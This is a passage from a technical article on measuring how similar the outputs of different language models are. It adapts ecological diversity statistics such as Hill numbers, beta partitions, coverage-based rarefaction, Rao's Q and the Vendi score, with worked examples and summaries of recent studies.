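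The order of pooling matters when the same kinds recur across prompts. For example, a model may compare both time and change to a river. Recurring kinds are unavoidable when a model checks work, because every item gets one of a few verdicts. If *a* means "correct" and *b* means "incorrect", the small table above describes two checkers that disagree about both items. Pooling over items first would make them look identical, because each marks half the items correct.

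### Which order suits homogenization

For most questions about homogenization, the models should be pooled first, within each prompt, because the worry is that people who ask the same thing will get the same kind of answer whichever model they use. In the swapped example, two people who put the same prompt to different models always get different answers, so the model beta is 2 when models are pooled first. The other order gives a model beta of 1, which would suggest that the second model adds no variety.

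The other order suits questions about the overall mix of text that models produce. Someone who read a lot of AI-written text without seeing the prompts would encounter *a* and *b* equally often, whichever model had written it. This sameness is relevant to concerns about a narrowing range of claims or a common writing style, but the prompt-by-prompt calculation misses it.

Reporting both orders also distinguishes two situations that give the same values under the preferred order. In the last row of this table, model A answers *a* to everything and model B answers *b* to everything.

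| Pattern of answers | Alpha | Model beta, pooling models first | Prompt beta, pooling models first | Model beta, pooling prompts first | Prompt beta, pooling prompts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models: *a* or *b*, then *c* or *d* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A: *a*, then *b*. B: *b*, then *a* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A: always *a*. B: always *b* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Pooling models first gives the same figures for the second and third rows. But in the third row each model gives the same response to every prompt, which a user could learn after one or two prompts, while in the second row which model gives *a* depends on the prompt. The two model betas distinguish these cases, since they are 2 and 1 in the second row and 2 and 2 in the third.

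Models and prompts do interact in real data. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 responses to each wording from each model, 12,000 in all. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response. They divided the variance of both measures among its sources.

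| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Wording of the prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and wording | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated responses in the same cell | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Combinations of model and prompt account for about an eighth of the variance in originality, because some wordings helped certain models far more than they helped others. A partition that assigned this eighth to either the model or the prompt would noticeably raise that factor's share.

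These figures describe scores, though, and not kinds of answer. Two models could earn the same originality score with entirely different ideas, in which case the scores would show no variance between models while model beta stood at its maximum. The reverse could also happen, if two models offered the same ideas in wordings that the scorer rated differently. (Longer ideas tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.35.)

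On tasks with right answers, interactions can be larger still. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports how much scores on reasoning benchmarks vary between systems, test items and repeated runs. Item difficulty and the interactions of systems with benchmarks and individual items accounted for most of the explained variance. Repeated runs accounted for only about 1%. The paper assigns variance to its sources in a fixed order, with tasks, items and methods before the number of tokens used, so that differences between benchmarks are not attributed to token use. A diversity partition also needs to be reported with its order and the reason for it, because readers cannot work out the order from the results.

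### Unequal weights

So far every model has counted equally, which fits an experiment with 50 responses per cell. It fits the public's experience less well, since far more people use some models than others. A researcher may prefer to weight the models by their number of users. Jost's alpha allows for weights *wⱼ* by replacing the plain mean of the *Sⱼ* with

(Σ *wⱼ*^*q* *Sⱼ*) / (Σ *wⱼ*^*q*)

At order 1, the exponents have no effect and the partition works normally. At other orders, they distort the weights and can produce absurd results. For example, suppose 90% of users have model A, which offers a river 80% of the time, and the other 10% have model C, which always offers a river. At order 2, squaring changes these weights to 98.8% and 1.2%. Alpha then reflects almost only model A, while the pool still includes all of C's rivers. Alpha is 1.52 and gamma is 1.46, so beta is 0.96, which would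 mean fewer than one distinct model. At order 1, beta is a sensible 1.02.

Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014), in *How to partition diversity*, avoid the problem by averaging with the ordinary weights at every order and calculating beta directly, by comparing each community with the pool, instead of dividing gamma by alpha. Their alpha and beta multiply exactly to gamma at order 1, but not always at other orders. For models A and C at order 2, their alpha is 1.45 and their beta is 1.02, which multiply to 1.48, while gamma is still 1.46. They accept this mismatch and reject Jost's requirement that alpha and beta together should determine gamma.

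So a researcher who needs unequal weights can have both the exact product and a beta that never falls below 1, but only at order 1. With equal weights, Jost's partition has both properties at every order. Unequal weights also lower the maximum beta. If 90% of users are on one model and 10% on another, model beta at order 1 cannot exceed 1.38, even if the two models never give the same answer. This is reasonable for describing what users see, since most of them use only one model, but it makes beta a poor measure of how different the models are.

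### Near-duplicate models

Equal weights also have a weakness, because the result depends on what the researcher counts as a model. Suppose three models have no kinds of answer in common, so that model beta is 3. The researcher then adds seven near-copies of the first, such as older versions or smaller siblings, for a total of ten models. Now 80% of the pooled answers come from one family, and model beta at order 1 drops to 1.89, even though the same three sets of answers are still available.

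Reeve and colleagues discuss the ecological version of this mistake, in which a surveyor draws a boundary through a uniform patch of forest and records two communities instead of one. They argue that such "shattering" should leave beta unchanged. Their own beta meets this requirement at every order, whereas Jost's meets it only at order 1. In either case, the pieces must split the weight of the original between them. In the example, model beta would return to 3 if the eight siblings split the third of the weight that their family had at the start. Studies that collect a fixed number of responses per model give each sibling a full share instead, so beta can change.

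Existing studies include many closely related models. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested come from three companies, and some behaviors differ by company. When asked for a metaphor about time, three of the four Google models offered several metaphors to choose from in more than 80% of their responses, while the OpenAI models never did. Haase and colleagues included both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as well as two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3, with and without a "thinking" step before the answer. The two Qwen versions had similar originality scores, but the thinking version listed 38% fewer ideas, so whether related models are near-duplicates depends on what a study measures.

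Models do nest within companies, so a hierarchy makes sense here. For a fixed prompt, model beta splits into a beta between companies and a beta between models of the same company, which multiply to give the total at order 1. In the example with eight siblings, the beta between families is 1.89 and the beta within families is 1, which shows that the siblings add no variety. The siblings' weight should depend on the question, since someone choosing among available models faces the duplicates too and should count them, while someone asking whether separate developers have arrived at the same answers should weight the developers equally.

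An average can also hide a single unusual model, which would matter to a person looking for a second opinion. Suppose nine out of ten equally weighted models are identical, and the tenth has nothing in common with them. Model beta is then 1.38, but the same value could also come from ten models that all differ slightly. Reeve and colleagues' framework gives each community (here, each model) its own beta. At order 1, this is the exponential of the relative entropy between the community and the pool, which measures how far the community's shares depart from the pooled ones. Each of the nine identical models has a beta of 1.11, and the tenth has a beta of 10.

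### The choice of prompts

Prompt beta depends even more on which prompts the researcher chooses. It will be close to 10 for ten unrelated questions and should stay near 1 for ten paraphrases of one question. Haase and colleagues' prompts were all versions of the plastic-bottle task, including one with spelling mistakes and one that told the model to act as a highly creative person. The 36.4% share for prompts in their results therefore measures the effect of wording, and would probably change a great deal if the prompts also differed in topic.

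A prompt beta generalizes beyond the prompts tested only if they are a sample from a larger set that the researcher has defined. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as such a sample, assuming that they are interchangeable wordings for measuring the same thing. This requires holding the task, the inserted content and the answer format constant. Averaging over more variants then reduces the error due to any one wording. The assumption is reasonable for paraphrases but much harder to justify for a list of topics, because nobody has defined the full set of things people might ask a model to write about.

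Calculating model beta one prompt at a time removes the variety between prompts, but the average still depends on which prompts are included. The number of ideas varied widely across the 12 metaphor topics in Schaeffer and colleagues' study. When another AI model labeled a sample of responses from all 15 models, the effective number of ideas was 1.57 for "change" and 1.63 for "time", but 4.33 for "food" and 4.90 for "nature". Model beta cannot exceed this pooled number for the same prompt, so by these labels the 15 models could count as at most 1.57 distinct models on "change".

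## Turning text into countable kinds and sampling enough of it

In the examples so far, each answer was a letter or a short phrase, so it was obvious whether two answers were of the same kind. Real responses are sentences or pages long. Researchers have to sort them into kinds before calculating a share, a Hill number or a beta, and the sorting rule alone can determine the result.

Suppose two models each give two answers equally often. One writes "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and the other writes "time is a stream" and "time is a burglar".

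| Answers are the same kind if they have | Alpha | Gamma | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same words | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| the same image (flowing water, stealing) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| any metaphor at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Judged by their words, the models have nothing in common. Judged by their images, they are identical.

Merging kinds cannot raise alpha or gamma. At order 1 it cannot raise model beta either, because a less detailed description of an answer cannot contain more information about which model wrote it. At order 0, however, merging can raise beta. If one model uses the kinds *a* and *b* and another uses *a*, *b* and *c*, beta is 3/2.5, or 1.2. Treating *a* and *b* as one kind raises it to 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

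### Ways of sorting

The simplest rule for sorting responses into kinds is exact match, perhaps after ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Anyone can repeat it, and it works well when the possible answers are few and short, as with multiple-choice questions or a checker's verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". It fails with longer text because almost every response is unique. If 25 models write 50 responses each and no two are identical, alpha is 50, gamma is 1,250 and beta is 25, the maximum, even if all 1,250 responses make the same point.

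Counting smaller units avoids this problem but changes what is measured, since a model can use many words to express few ideas. Srivastava, who counted words in the GPT-2 experiment, repeated the analysis with eight ways of dividing the text into units. In 12 of 13 distinct measurements, min-entropy still switched from loss to gain at a lower temperature than richness did, so that finding doesn't depend much on the unit.

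People can also read and label the responses, or a language model can label them, as in the metaphor counts by Schaeffer and colleagues. Labels can follow any written rule. But judgments of sameness do not always sort responses into separate groups. A reader might match "time is a river that robs its banks" with both "time is a river" and "time is a thief", but not match those two with each other. The researcher then has to decide whether one shared match is enough to put all three in one kind.

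Clustering embeddings takes much less work. An algorithm groups texts whose vectors are close together, using a similarity cut-off that the researcher chooses. But contradictory texts can also have similar vectors. In an example from Wright and colleagues, the statements that Claude Shannon is and is not the father of information theory have a cosine similarity of 0.94. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" in the positive statement still leaves a similarity of 0.805. If the cut-off is 0.8 and a text can join a group by being similar enough to just one member, all three statements count as the same claim. A cut-off of 0.95 would separate them, but it would probably also separate many paraphrases of the same claim.

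Entailment is a stricter test. One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Two statements that entail each other make the same claim, even if their wording differs. "Shannon, an American, founded information theory" entails "Shannon founded information theory", but not the reverse, so they count as two claims. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues grouped a model's answers by mutual entailment to look for made-up ones. The test suits factual statements but is of little use for a riddle or a short story, where the variety that matters is in plot and tone.

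### The right grouping depends on the task

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that no single rule for what makes two responses meaningfully different can work for every prompt. They divide prompts into eight categories and specify a rule for each.

| Type of task | Example | What counts as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
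| Several correct answers | Name any Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | A different outcome |
| Problem with one checkable solution | Count the divisors of 196 | A different method |
| Problem with many workable solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | A different method |
| Factual inquiry | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | A different factual perspective |
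| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Different creative elements, such as genre or theme |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | A different view |

The choice of category affects how much diversity we measure. Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 196 has. One solution might list all nine, while another might factor 196 into 2² × 7² and multiply (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). These solutions count as one kind if we sort by answer and two if we sort by method. A model that always reaches nine is working properly, but a student who didn't follow the first explanation would want the second.

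To check these definitions against ordinary judgment, Jain and colleagues had 22 people label 105 pairs of responses as "same" or "different". Half were given the definition for the relevant category, and the other half were asked only whether a user would see a meaningful difference. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that people apply something like these definitions without being given them. Language models given the definitions also matched the votes better than generic scores did. However, the study was small, with five prompts per category and none from the mathematical category. Individual labelers agreed 99% of the time on questions with one correct answer but only 74% of the time on creative writing, so the kinds are least settled for the prompts that homogenization studies use most.

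In a second experiment, the researchers asked models for "different" or "diverse" responses without saying in what way. On questions with only one correct answer, the models gave about two distinct answers per five responses, so at least one of the two had to be wrong. A score that rewards any change in the text would count these wrong answers as an improvement. On mathematics problems, the generic requests did not produce different methods, but requests that named the desired difference produced two or three.

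Choosing the rule automatically introduces errors. Commercial models put about 85% of prompts in the right category, compared with about 50% for open-weight models.

*Structure-Aware Diversity Pursuit as an AI Safety Strategy against Homogenization* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) proposes scoring each text from 0 to 1 on every feature of interest, such as whether it portrays a woman, instead of assigning it to one exclusive kind. One story could then count under several headings. This fits stories better than a single label does, but researchers would still have to choose which features to score, just as they would have to choose the kinds.

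Checking work raises the same question. Two AI reviewers may both reject a piece of code, one because of a security hole and the other because of a rounding error. Classifying their answers by verdict gives one kind, which is enough if the aim is to stop the code from being released. Anyone who has to repair the code needs to classify them by the reason for rejection, which gives two kinds.

### Seventy million claims

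Wright and colleagues' four-step comparison of language models with web search is the fullest example of these choices.

To generate responses, the team began with 1,000 prompt templates, kept the 479 that asked for information, and drew 200 of those at random. One example is a request for an essay on a given topic. Of the 155 topics, 30 were general (such as democracy and nuclear weapons) and 125 were people and events from 12 countries. The 27 models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families and dated from November 2022 to August 2025. Each model answered every template on every topic twice, once from memory and once with retrieval, which adds relevant passages from web pages to the prompt. This gave about 1.7 million responses (27 models × 155 topics × 200 templates × 2).

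**Splitting responses into claims.** A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, processed each response three sentences at a time and extracted the separate claims about the topic, producing 70 million claims, or about 41 per response. The team had tested three sets of instructions for this step. The set that missed the fewest claims, 0.06 per passage, scored 4.58 out of 5 for claim quality. The team chose a set that missed 0.25 per passage but scored 4.69, because it valued accuracy over completeness.

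**Grouping the claims.** For each claim in turn, the program used embeddings to find the six most similar earlier claims. In a pilot with ten candidates per claim, 98.4% of matches were among the closest six. A smaller model trained to recognize entailment then checked whether each claim in a pair entailed the other. If both did, the pair matched. The new claim joined the group of its best match, or started a new group if it had no match. Because a claim needed to match only one member to join a group, groups could grow through chains of near-equivalent claims. The program therefore used an embedding-based method to split any group of more than 100 claims. Grouping all the claims took about 744 million entailment checks.

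To measure diversity, the team calculated the Hill number of order 1 for each model and topic after adjusting the samples to equal coverage, a correction explained below.

Seventy million claims are too many to check by hand, so the team used a judge model to assess the grouping. Two people first rated a small sample, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then wrote instructions for the judge, whose ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.60 to 0.68 on the graded questions. The judge gave the groups 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion. It also found that 13.8% of the ungrouped claims it compared with a similar group belonged in that group. Clustering the same claims by embeddings alone reduced that share of such claims to 0.4%, but cohesion fell to 3.48. The team hadn't tuned the embedding method, so a better version might narrow the gap. The human raters correlated at only 0.44 on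 cohesion, which limits what differences between these scores can show.

The main results were as follows:

- **Time.** Diversity rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 produced more than five times as many effective claims per topic as GPT-4o, released a year earlier.
- **Web search.** The top 40 Google results for a topic contained an effective 3,110 claims on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 of GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is larger, because the web sample was less complete than the models' samples.
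- **Retrieval.** Models had an effective number of about 940 claims when answering from memory, and retrieval added about 660. The gain was greatest for countries whose topics had the most varied search results.
- **Model size.** Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) produced about 220 more effective claims than medium ones, and large models (27 billion or more) about 190 fewer.

The group also matched the claims the models made from memory to Wikipedia articles. For five of eight countries, the models reproduced significantly more of the English article than of the local-language one. The reverse was not true for any country.

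The rise over time is the best supported of the main results, since it appears in three separate families. The comparison with search needs more care because the 40 web pages have many authors, so their figure includes differences between sources, while each model's figure describes a single source. The comparison shows whether someone who read all 40 pages would meet more claims than someone who put 200 prompts to one model. It does not show that a model is less varied than a typical web page, or that several models together are less varied than the web. The newest model dates from August 2025 and the trend was upward, so the gap may have closed since.

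The effect of model size is harder to interpret. The team suggests that large models memorize more, which narrows what they write about a topic. But false claims also count as kinds, and small models make more mistakes. Some of their extra diversity may be error, and the study did not measure accuracy.

Each model answered each prompt only once per setting, so a topic's Hill number can't separate variety due to resampling from variety due to prompt wording. Counting claims still revealed effects that a cruder score, average cosine similarity, missed. By that score, search was still more varied than the models for the same responses, but there was no effect of retrieval or model size and little of the trend over time.

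### Small samples make identical models look different

Suppose the sorting is perfect. Two models are exactly alike, and each draws evenly from the same 100 kinds of answer, so model beta is 1. A researcher who doesn't know this collects five responses from each. The expected number of kinds in *m* responses is

Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*m*]

because (1 − *pᵢ*)^*m* is the chance that all *m* responses miss kind *i*. One model's five responses should contain 100 × (1 − 0.99⁵) = 4.90 kinds, and the pooled ten should contain 100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 9.56. Dividing these gives a beta of 1.95, almost the maximum of 2, so the researcher would conclude that the models have next to nothing in common. With 50 responses each, the usual number in studies of the hivemind, beta would still be 1.61.

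Ecologists call this a sampling effect. McGlinn, Blowes and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling nonrandom structure from random placement when estimating β-diversity*, illustrate it with a sample of 40 animals from a region of 50 species. At least ten species must be absent, and a second sample will miss a different set, so the two places look different even if they are not. The error grows with the number of kinds. In simulations from Engel, Blowes and colleagues' *Using coverage-based rarefaction to infer non-random species distributions* (2021), animals scattered at random gave a beta of 1.11 with 80 species and 1.38 with 450. Prompts with many possible answers will therefore tend to show the largest false differences between language models.

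Small samples usually distort Hill numbers more at low orders of *q*. In another imaginary case, two identical models give one stock answer half the time and otherwise choose evenly among 500 rare ones, each with a share of 0.1%. The table shows the expected Hill numbers for 50 responses per model.

| Order | True diversity | One model, 50 responses | Both models, 100 responses | Apparent beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
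| *q* = 0 | 501 | 25.4 | 48.6 | 1.91 |
| *q* = 1 | 44.7 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 1.39 |
| *q* = 2 | 3.99 | 3.77 | 3.88 | 1.03 |

At order 0, every rare answer counts as much as the stock one, and a sample of 50 responses misses about 95% of the rare answers. Richness, the order 0 Hill number, is the hardest to estimate because no sample can rule out a large number of kinds too rare to have appeared in it. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) advises against projecting richness beyond about twice the sample size. Order 2 depends mainly on the stock answer's share, which can be estimated well from even a modest sample.

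High orders help only if some kinds are common. With 100 equally common kinds and five responses per model, order 2 gives 4.81 and 9.17, for a beta of 1.91, which is hardly better than 1.95. Most of this error arises because the usual formula for order 2 lets each response match itself. Counting only pairs of different responses removes it. If kind *i* occurs *Xᵢ* times among *n* responses, the corrected estimate is

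*n*(*n* − 1) / Σ *Xᵢ*(*Xᵢ* − 1)

This estimate is nearly unbiased in large samples but useless in tiny ones. If five responses are drawn from 100 equally common kinds, there is about a 90% chance that no two are of the same kind, which makes the estimate infinite.

### Coverage and rarefaction

One remedy is to compare samples with equal coverage, which is the share of a model's output distribution that belongs to kinds already seen. If coverage is 0.9, the next response has a 10% chance of being a new kind. We don't know the full distribution, but we can estimate coverage using the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample.

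Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the reasoning during the Second World War while breaking codes. If the next response is of a new kind, it will be the only one of its kind in the enlarged sample. Since the order of the responses doesn't matter, the chance of this is about the same as the chance that a response picked from the existing sample is the only one of its kind. That chance is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once. The simplest estimate of coverage is therefore 1 − *f*₁/*n*. The Chao–Jost estimator refines it with *f*₂, the number of kinds seen twice:

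coverage ≈ 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂]

*Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) lists beetle counts from a patch of regrown forest and a patch of old forest. The regrown forest yielded 976 beetles of 140 species, with 70 species seen once and 17 twice. The old forest yielded 237 beetles of 112 species, with 84 seen once and 10 twice. The formula gives a coverage of 93% for the regrown forest and 65% for the old one.

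To compare the sites, we can shrink the larger sample, which ecologists call rarefaction. If a sample of *n* contains *S* kinds, a random subsample of *m* should contain

*S* − Σ choose(*n* − *Xᵢ*, *m*) / choose(*n*, *m*)

kinds, where choose(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*. Each term in the sum is the probability that the subsample misses kind *i*. The expected coverage of the subsample is

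1 − Σ (*Xᵢ*/*n*) × choose(*n* − *Xᵢ*, *m*) / choose(*n* − 1, *m*)

so a researcher can look for the *m* that brings every sample down to the coverage of the least complete one.

| Comparison | Regrown forest | Old forest |
|---|---|---|
| All beetles | 140 species | 112 species |
| Equal size (237 beetles) | about 70 | 112 |
| Equal coverage (65%) | about 31 | 112 |

The old forest has 1.6 times as many species as the regrown forest at equal sample size and 3.6 times as many at equal coverage, although the regrown forest has the higher raw count. Comparing at equal size understates the difference because 237 beetles are a fairly complete sample of the regrown forest but a very incomplete sample of the old one. Richness at equal coverage also satisfies the replication principle, while richness at equal size doesn't (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues 2013, appendix).

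Wright and colleagues chose equal coverage for the same reason. Giving every model the same 200 prompts can make the comparison unfair, because the responses may cover everything a repetitive model produces but only a small part of what a varied one produces.

Coverage estimates depend heavily on kinds seen only once, and sorting errors often create such kinds. Biologists have the same problem when they identify microbes by DNA, because a reading error can make a known species look like a new one. Species seen only once can make up more than 60% of the total. Chiu and Chao (2016) explain in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* that the false ones inflate diversity estimates, especially at low orders. They discard the observed number of species seen once, *f*₁, and estimate it from species seen more often. For large samples, the simplest estimate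 is 2*f*₂²/(3*f*₃), which they refine using *f*₄.

A paraphrase that the program fails to merge has the same effect as a misread gene, so the 13.8% of ungrouped claims that belonged elsewhere probably raised the diversity figures in the claims study. The correction may not work for text, because it assumes that kinds seen two or more times are genuine, and a language model can easily repeat an odd phrasing that the program fails to recognize.

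### Shuffling the model labels

Another remedy keeps the samples as they are and estimates how large beta would be if the models were identical. For each prompt, the researcher pools the responses from all the models and randomly reassigns them, giving each model as many as it had before. Averaging beta over many shuffles, for example 1,000, gives a null baseline that reflects sampling alone. The share of shuffles with a beta at least as high as the observed one indicates how easily chance could have produced the result. In the example with 100 kinds, the baseline would also average about 1.95, so the observed beta would give no evidence that the two models differ.

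The researcher has to shuffle within prompts, because otherwise differences between prompts would affect the baseline. When one response contains many claims, the researcher should move whole responses rather than single claims. Claims that appear together are not independent, and scattering them would make the baseline too low.

A shuffled baseline prevents false alarms, but it cannot make up for missing data. Suppose the two models instead have 100 kinds each and share none of them, so that the true beta is 2, the maximum for two models. With five responses per model, the observed beta is 2 and the baseline is about 1.98, so the test would almost never detect the difference. The gap between observed and baseline values therefore depends on sample size and the number of kinds, as well as on how much the models differ. Ecologists still disagree about how to define the baseline and express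 deviations from it, and Engel and colleagues note the criticism that the method does not account for how complete the samples are.

Their own method avoids shuffling. It rarefies the pool to the size of a single sample and compares alpha and gamma at that size. Five responses from the pool of ten should contain 4.90 kinds, the same as five from one model, so beta returns to 1. But when samples really do differ, equal numbers alone do not make beta comparable between regions. In one of their simulations, two patches with no species in common had a beta of 1.74 when the region had 100 species and 1.47 when it had 500, although both should be 2. Comparing the two regions at equal coverage of the pool made the values nearly identical. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with beta diversity under a framework of Hill numbers* (Chao, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) applies coverage-based comparison to the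 multiplicative partition, and the software package *iNEXT.beta3D* calculates alpha, beta and gamma at a common coverage.

None of these corrections can fix a bad sorting rule. If a program separates claims by phrasing, and each company's models tend to use different phrases, the observed beta will stay above the baseline however many responses the researcher collects, even if the models make exactly the same claims.

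## Rao's Q, Leinster-Cobbold numbers and the Vendi score

Hill numbers don't account for how similar two kinds are. If "time is a river" and "time is a stream" count as separate kinds, a model that uses each equally often has an effective number of 2 at every order, the same as a model that splits evenly between "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

The solution is to give each pair of kinds a similarity score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and use these scores to calculate diversity. Ecologists also do this for related species.

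### Rao's Q

Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, defined diversity as the average difference between two individuals drawn at random. If kinds *i* and *j* have shares *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* and a dissimilarity *dᵢⱼ*, which is 0 when *i* and *j* are the same kind, then

Q = Σ *pᵢ* *pⱼ* *dᵢⱼ*

where the sum runs over all pairs of kinds. If every two different kinds have a dissimilarity of 1, Q is the Gini–Simpson index. Suppose instead that the river and the stream have a similarity of 0.8, and so a dissimilarity of 0.2. For the model that alternates between them, Q is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. For the model that alternates between a river and a thief with nothing in common, it is 0.5.

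The formula also works without sorting responses into kinds. A researcher can treat each of *n* responses as its own kind with a share of 1/*n*, and Q is then the average dissimilarity over all pairs. Studies that report an average cosine similarity are therefore reporting 1 − Q, except that they normally don't pair each response with itself.

Like the Gini–Simpson index, Q is not an effective number, so ratios and percentage changes in it can be misleading. However, Rao showed that it can be split into within-population and between-population parts that sum to the total, which makes it convenient for tables of models and prompts.

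### Leinster-Cobbold numbers

Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, keep the Hill number's averaging of rarities but change the rarity itself, which was 1/*pᵢ*. They write *Zᵢⱼ* for the similarity of kinds *i* and *j*, and calculate

(*Zp*)ᵢ = Σ *Zᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*

which is the average similarity between kind *i* and a random response. They call this the kind's ordinariness. A kind can be ordinary because it is common or because it resembles other common kinds. Putting 1/(*Zp*)ᵢ in place of 1/*pᵢ* gives the Leinster-Cobbold number of order *q*:

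(Σ *pᵢ* (*Zp*)ᵢ^(*q* − 1))^(1/(1 − *q*))

If different kinds have zero similarity, the ordinariness of a kind is its share. Each term in the sum is then *pᵢ*^*q*, and the formula reduces to the Hill number.

At order 2, the sum is the average similarity of two random responses. With dissimilarity defined as one minus similarity, that average is 1 − Q, so

order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number = 1/(mean similarity) = 1/(1 − Q)

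The model with the river and the stream now scores 1/0.9, or 1.11, while the one with the river and the thief still scores 2.

Taking similarity into account can reverse a ranking. Leinster and Cobbold reanalyze counts of six butterfly species from a rainforest in Ecuador, where most of the butterflies in the canopy belonged to a single genus. They give two species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5 and other pairs 0. At order 2, their data yield these figures:

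| | Canopy | Understorey |
|---|---|---|
| Hill number | 3.68 | 3.21 |
| Leinster-Cobbold number | 2.43 | 2.84 |

The canopy is more diverse by the Hill number but less diverse by the Leinster-Cobbold number. Leinster and Cobbold admit that the similarity of 0.5 is arbitrary. But using a Hill number means assuming a similarity of 0, which is less plausible for two species of the same genus.

Accounting for similarity also reduces the effect of sorting errors that inflate counts of claims. Leinster and Cobbold imagine three unrelated species with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, where taxonomists then reclassify the most common one as two species of 30% each. The Hill number of order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, but the Leinster-Cobbold number rises only to 1.75 if the two new species have a similarity of 0.9. Likewise, a program that mistakes a paraphrase for a new claim inflates the diversity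 number less if the similarity score recognizes the paraphrase.

### The Vendi score

Most machine-learning researchers who want an effective number use a different formula, the Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng (2023) introduced it in *The Vendi Score*, drawing on ecology and quantum physics. The formula starts from the responses themselves, so researchers don't need to sort them into kinds or calculate each kind's share.

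1. Fill an *n* × *n* matrix *K* with the similarity of every pair of responses. Each response has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the diagonal consists of ones.
2. Divide the matrix by *n* and find its eigenvalues, *λ₁* to *λₙ*. Roughly, each eigenvalue measures how much of the sample lies along one of *n* independent directions. The eigenvalues add up to 1, and none is negative as long as the similarity function meets a technical condition (positive semidefiniteness), which cosine similarity does.
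3. Treat the eigenvalues as if they were the shares of *n* kinds, and calculate their Hill number.

Friedman and Dieng used order 1, which gives exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*). Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the score to every order:

(Σ *λᵢ*^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

They also proved that the Vendi score reduces to the ordinary Hill number when distinct kinds have zero similarity. For example, model A's 100 responses consist of 80 rivers, 10 thieves, 5 sculptors and 5 candles. If responses have a similarity of 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds, the similarity matrix has four square blocks of ones and zeros elsewhere. An *m* × *m* block of ones has a single nonzero eigenvalue, *m*, so dividing the matrix by 100 gives nonzero eigenvalues of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which are the shares of the four kinds. The Vendi scores are therefore the Hill numbers already calculated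 for model A, such as 2.03 at order 1.

When similarities lie between 0 and 1, the Vendi score and the Leinster-Cobbold number part ways, and order 2 shows how. For any symmetric matrix, the squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries. The entries here are *Kᵢⱼ*/*n*, so

Σ *λᵢ*² = Σ *Kᵢⱼ*²/*n*² = mean squared similarity

order-2 Vendi score = 1/(mean squared similarity)

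Squaring similarities between 0 and 1 never makes them larger, so for these similarities the order-2 Vendi score is never below the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number. The identity also lets researchers compute the score without eigenvalues. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026) use this shortcut in *Conditional Vendi Score*, a version of the measure that removes variety due to the prompts.

Two responses with a similarity of 0.8, such as the river and the stream, are enough to compare the formulas. The matrix *K*/2 has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

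| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi, order 1 | exp(−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1) | 1.38 |
| Vendi, order 2 | 1/(0.81 + 0.01) | 1.22 |
| Leinster-Cobbold, any order | 1/0.9 | 1.11 |

All three are effective numbers computed from the same similarity, and all three equal 2 for two unrelated responses and 1 for two identical ones. A paper that reports "an effective number of 1.4 answers" therefore needs to state which formula it used.

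### What the eigenvalues add

Suppose that metaphors for time vary in image (a river or a thief) and in tone (hopeful or gloomy), and that two metaphors get half a point of similarity for sharing an image and half for sharing a tone. One model produces only hopeful rivers and gloomy thieves, in equal numbers. Another produces all four combinations equally often. The average similarity is 0.5 for both models, so they have the same Q and the same Leinster-Cobbold number, which is 2. The order-1 Vendi score is 2 for the first model and 2.83 for the second. Friedman and Dieng use a similar example with colored shapes to argue that their score accounts for correlations between features, and it is clearly better than the other two measures in this respect.

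Average cosine similarity loses this information. If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is the squared length of the average embedding, so nothing else about the arrangement of the responses affects it. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the equivalent result that Q is twice the variance of the points when dissimilarity is squared distance. Variance measures how widely the responses are spread, but not how many clusters they form.

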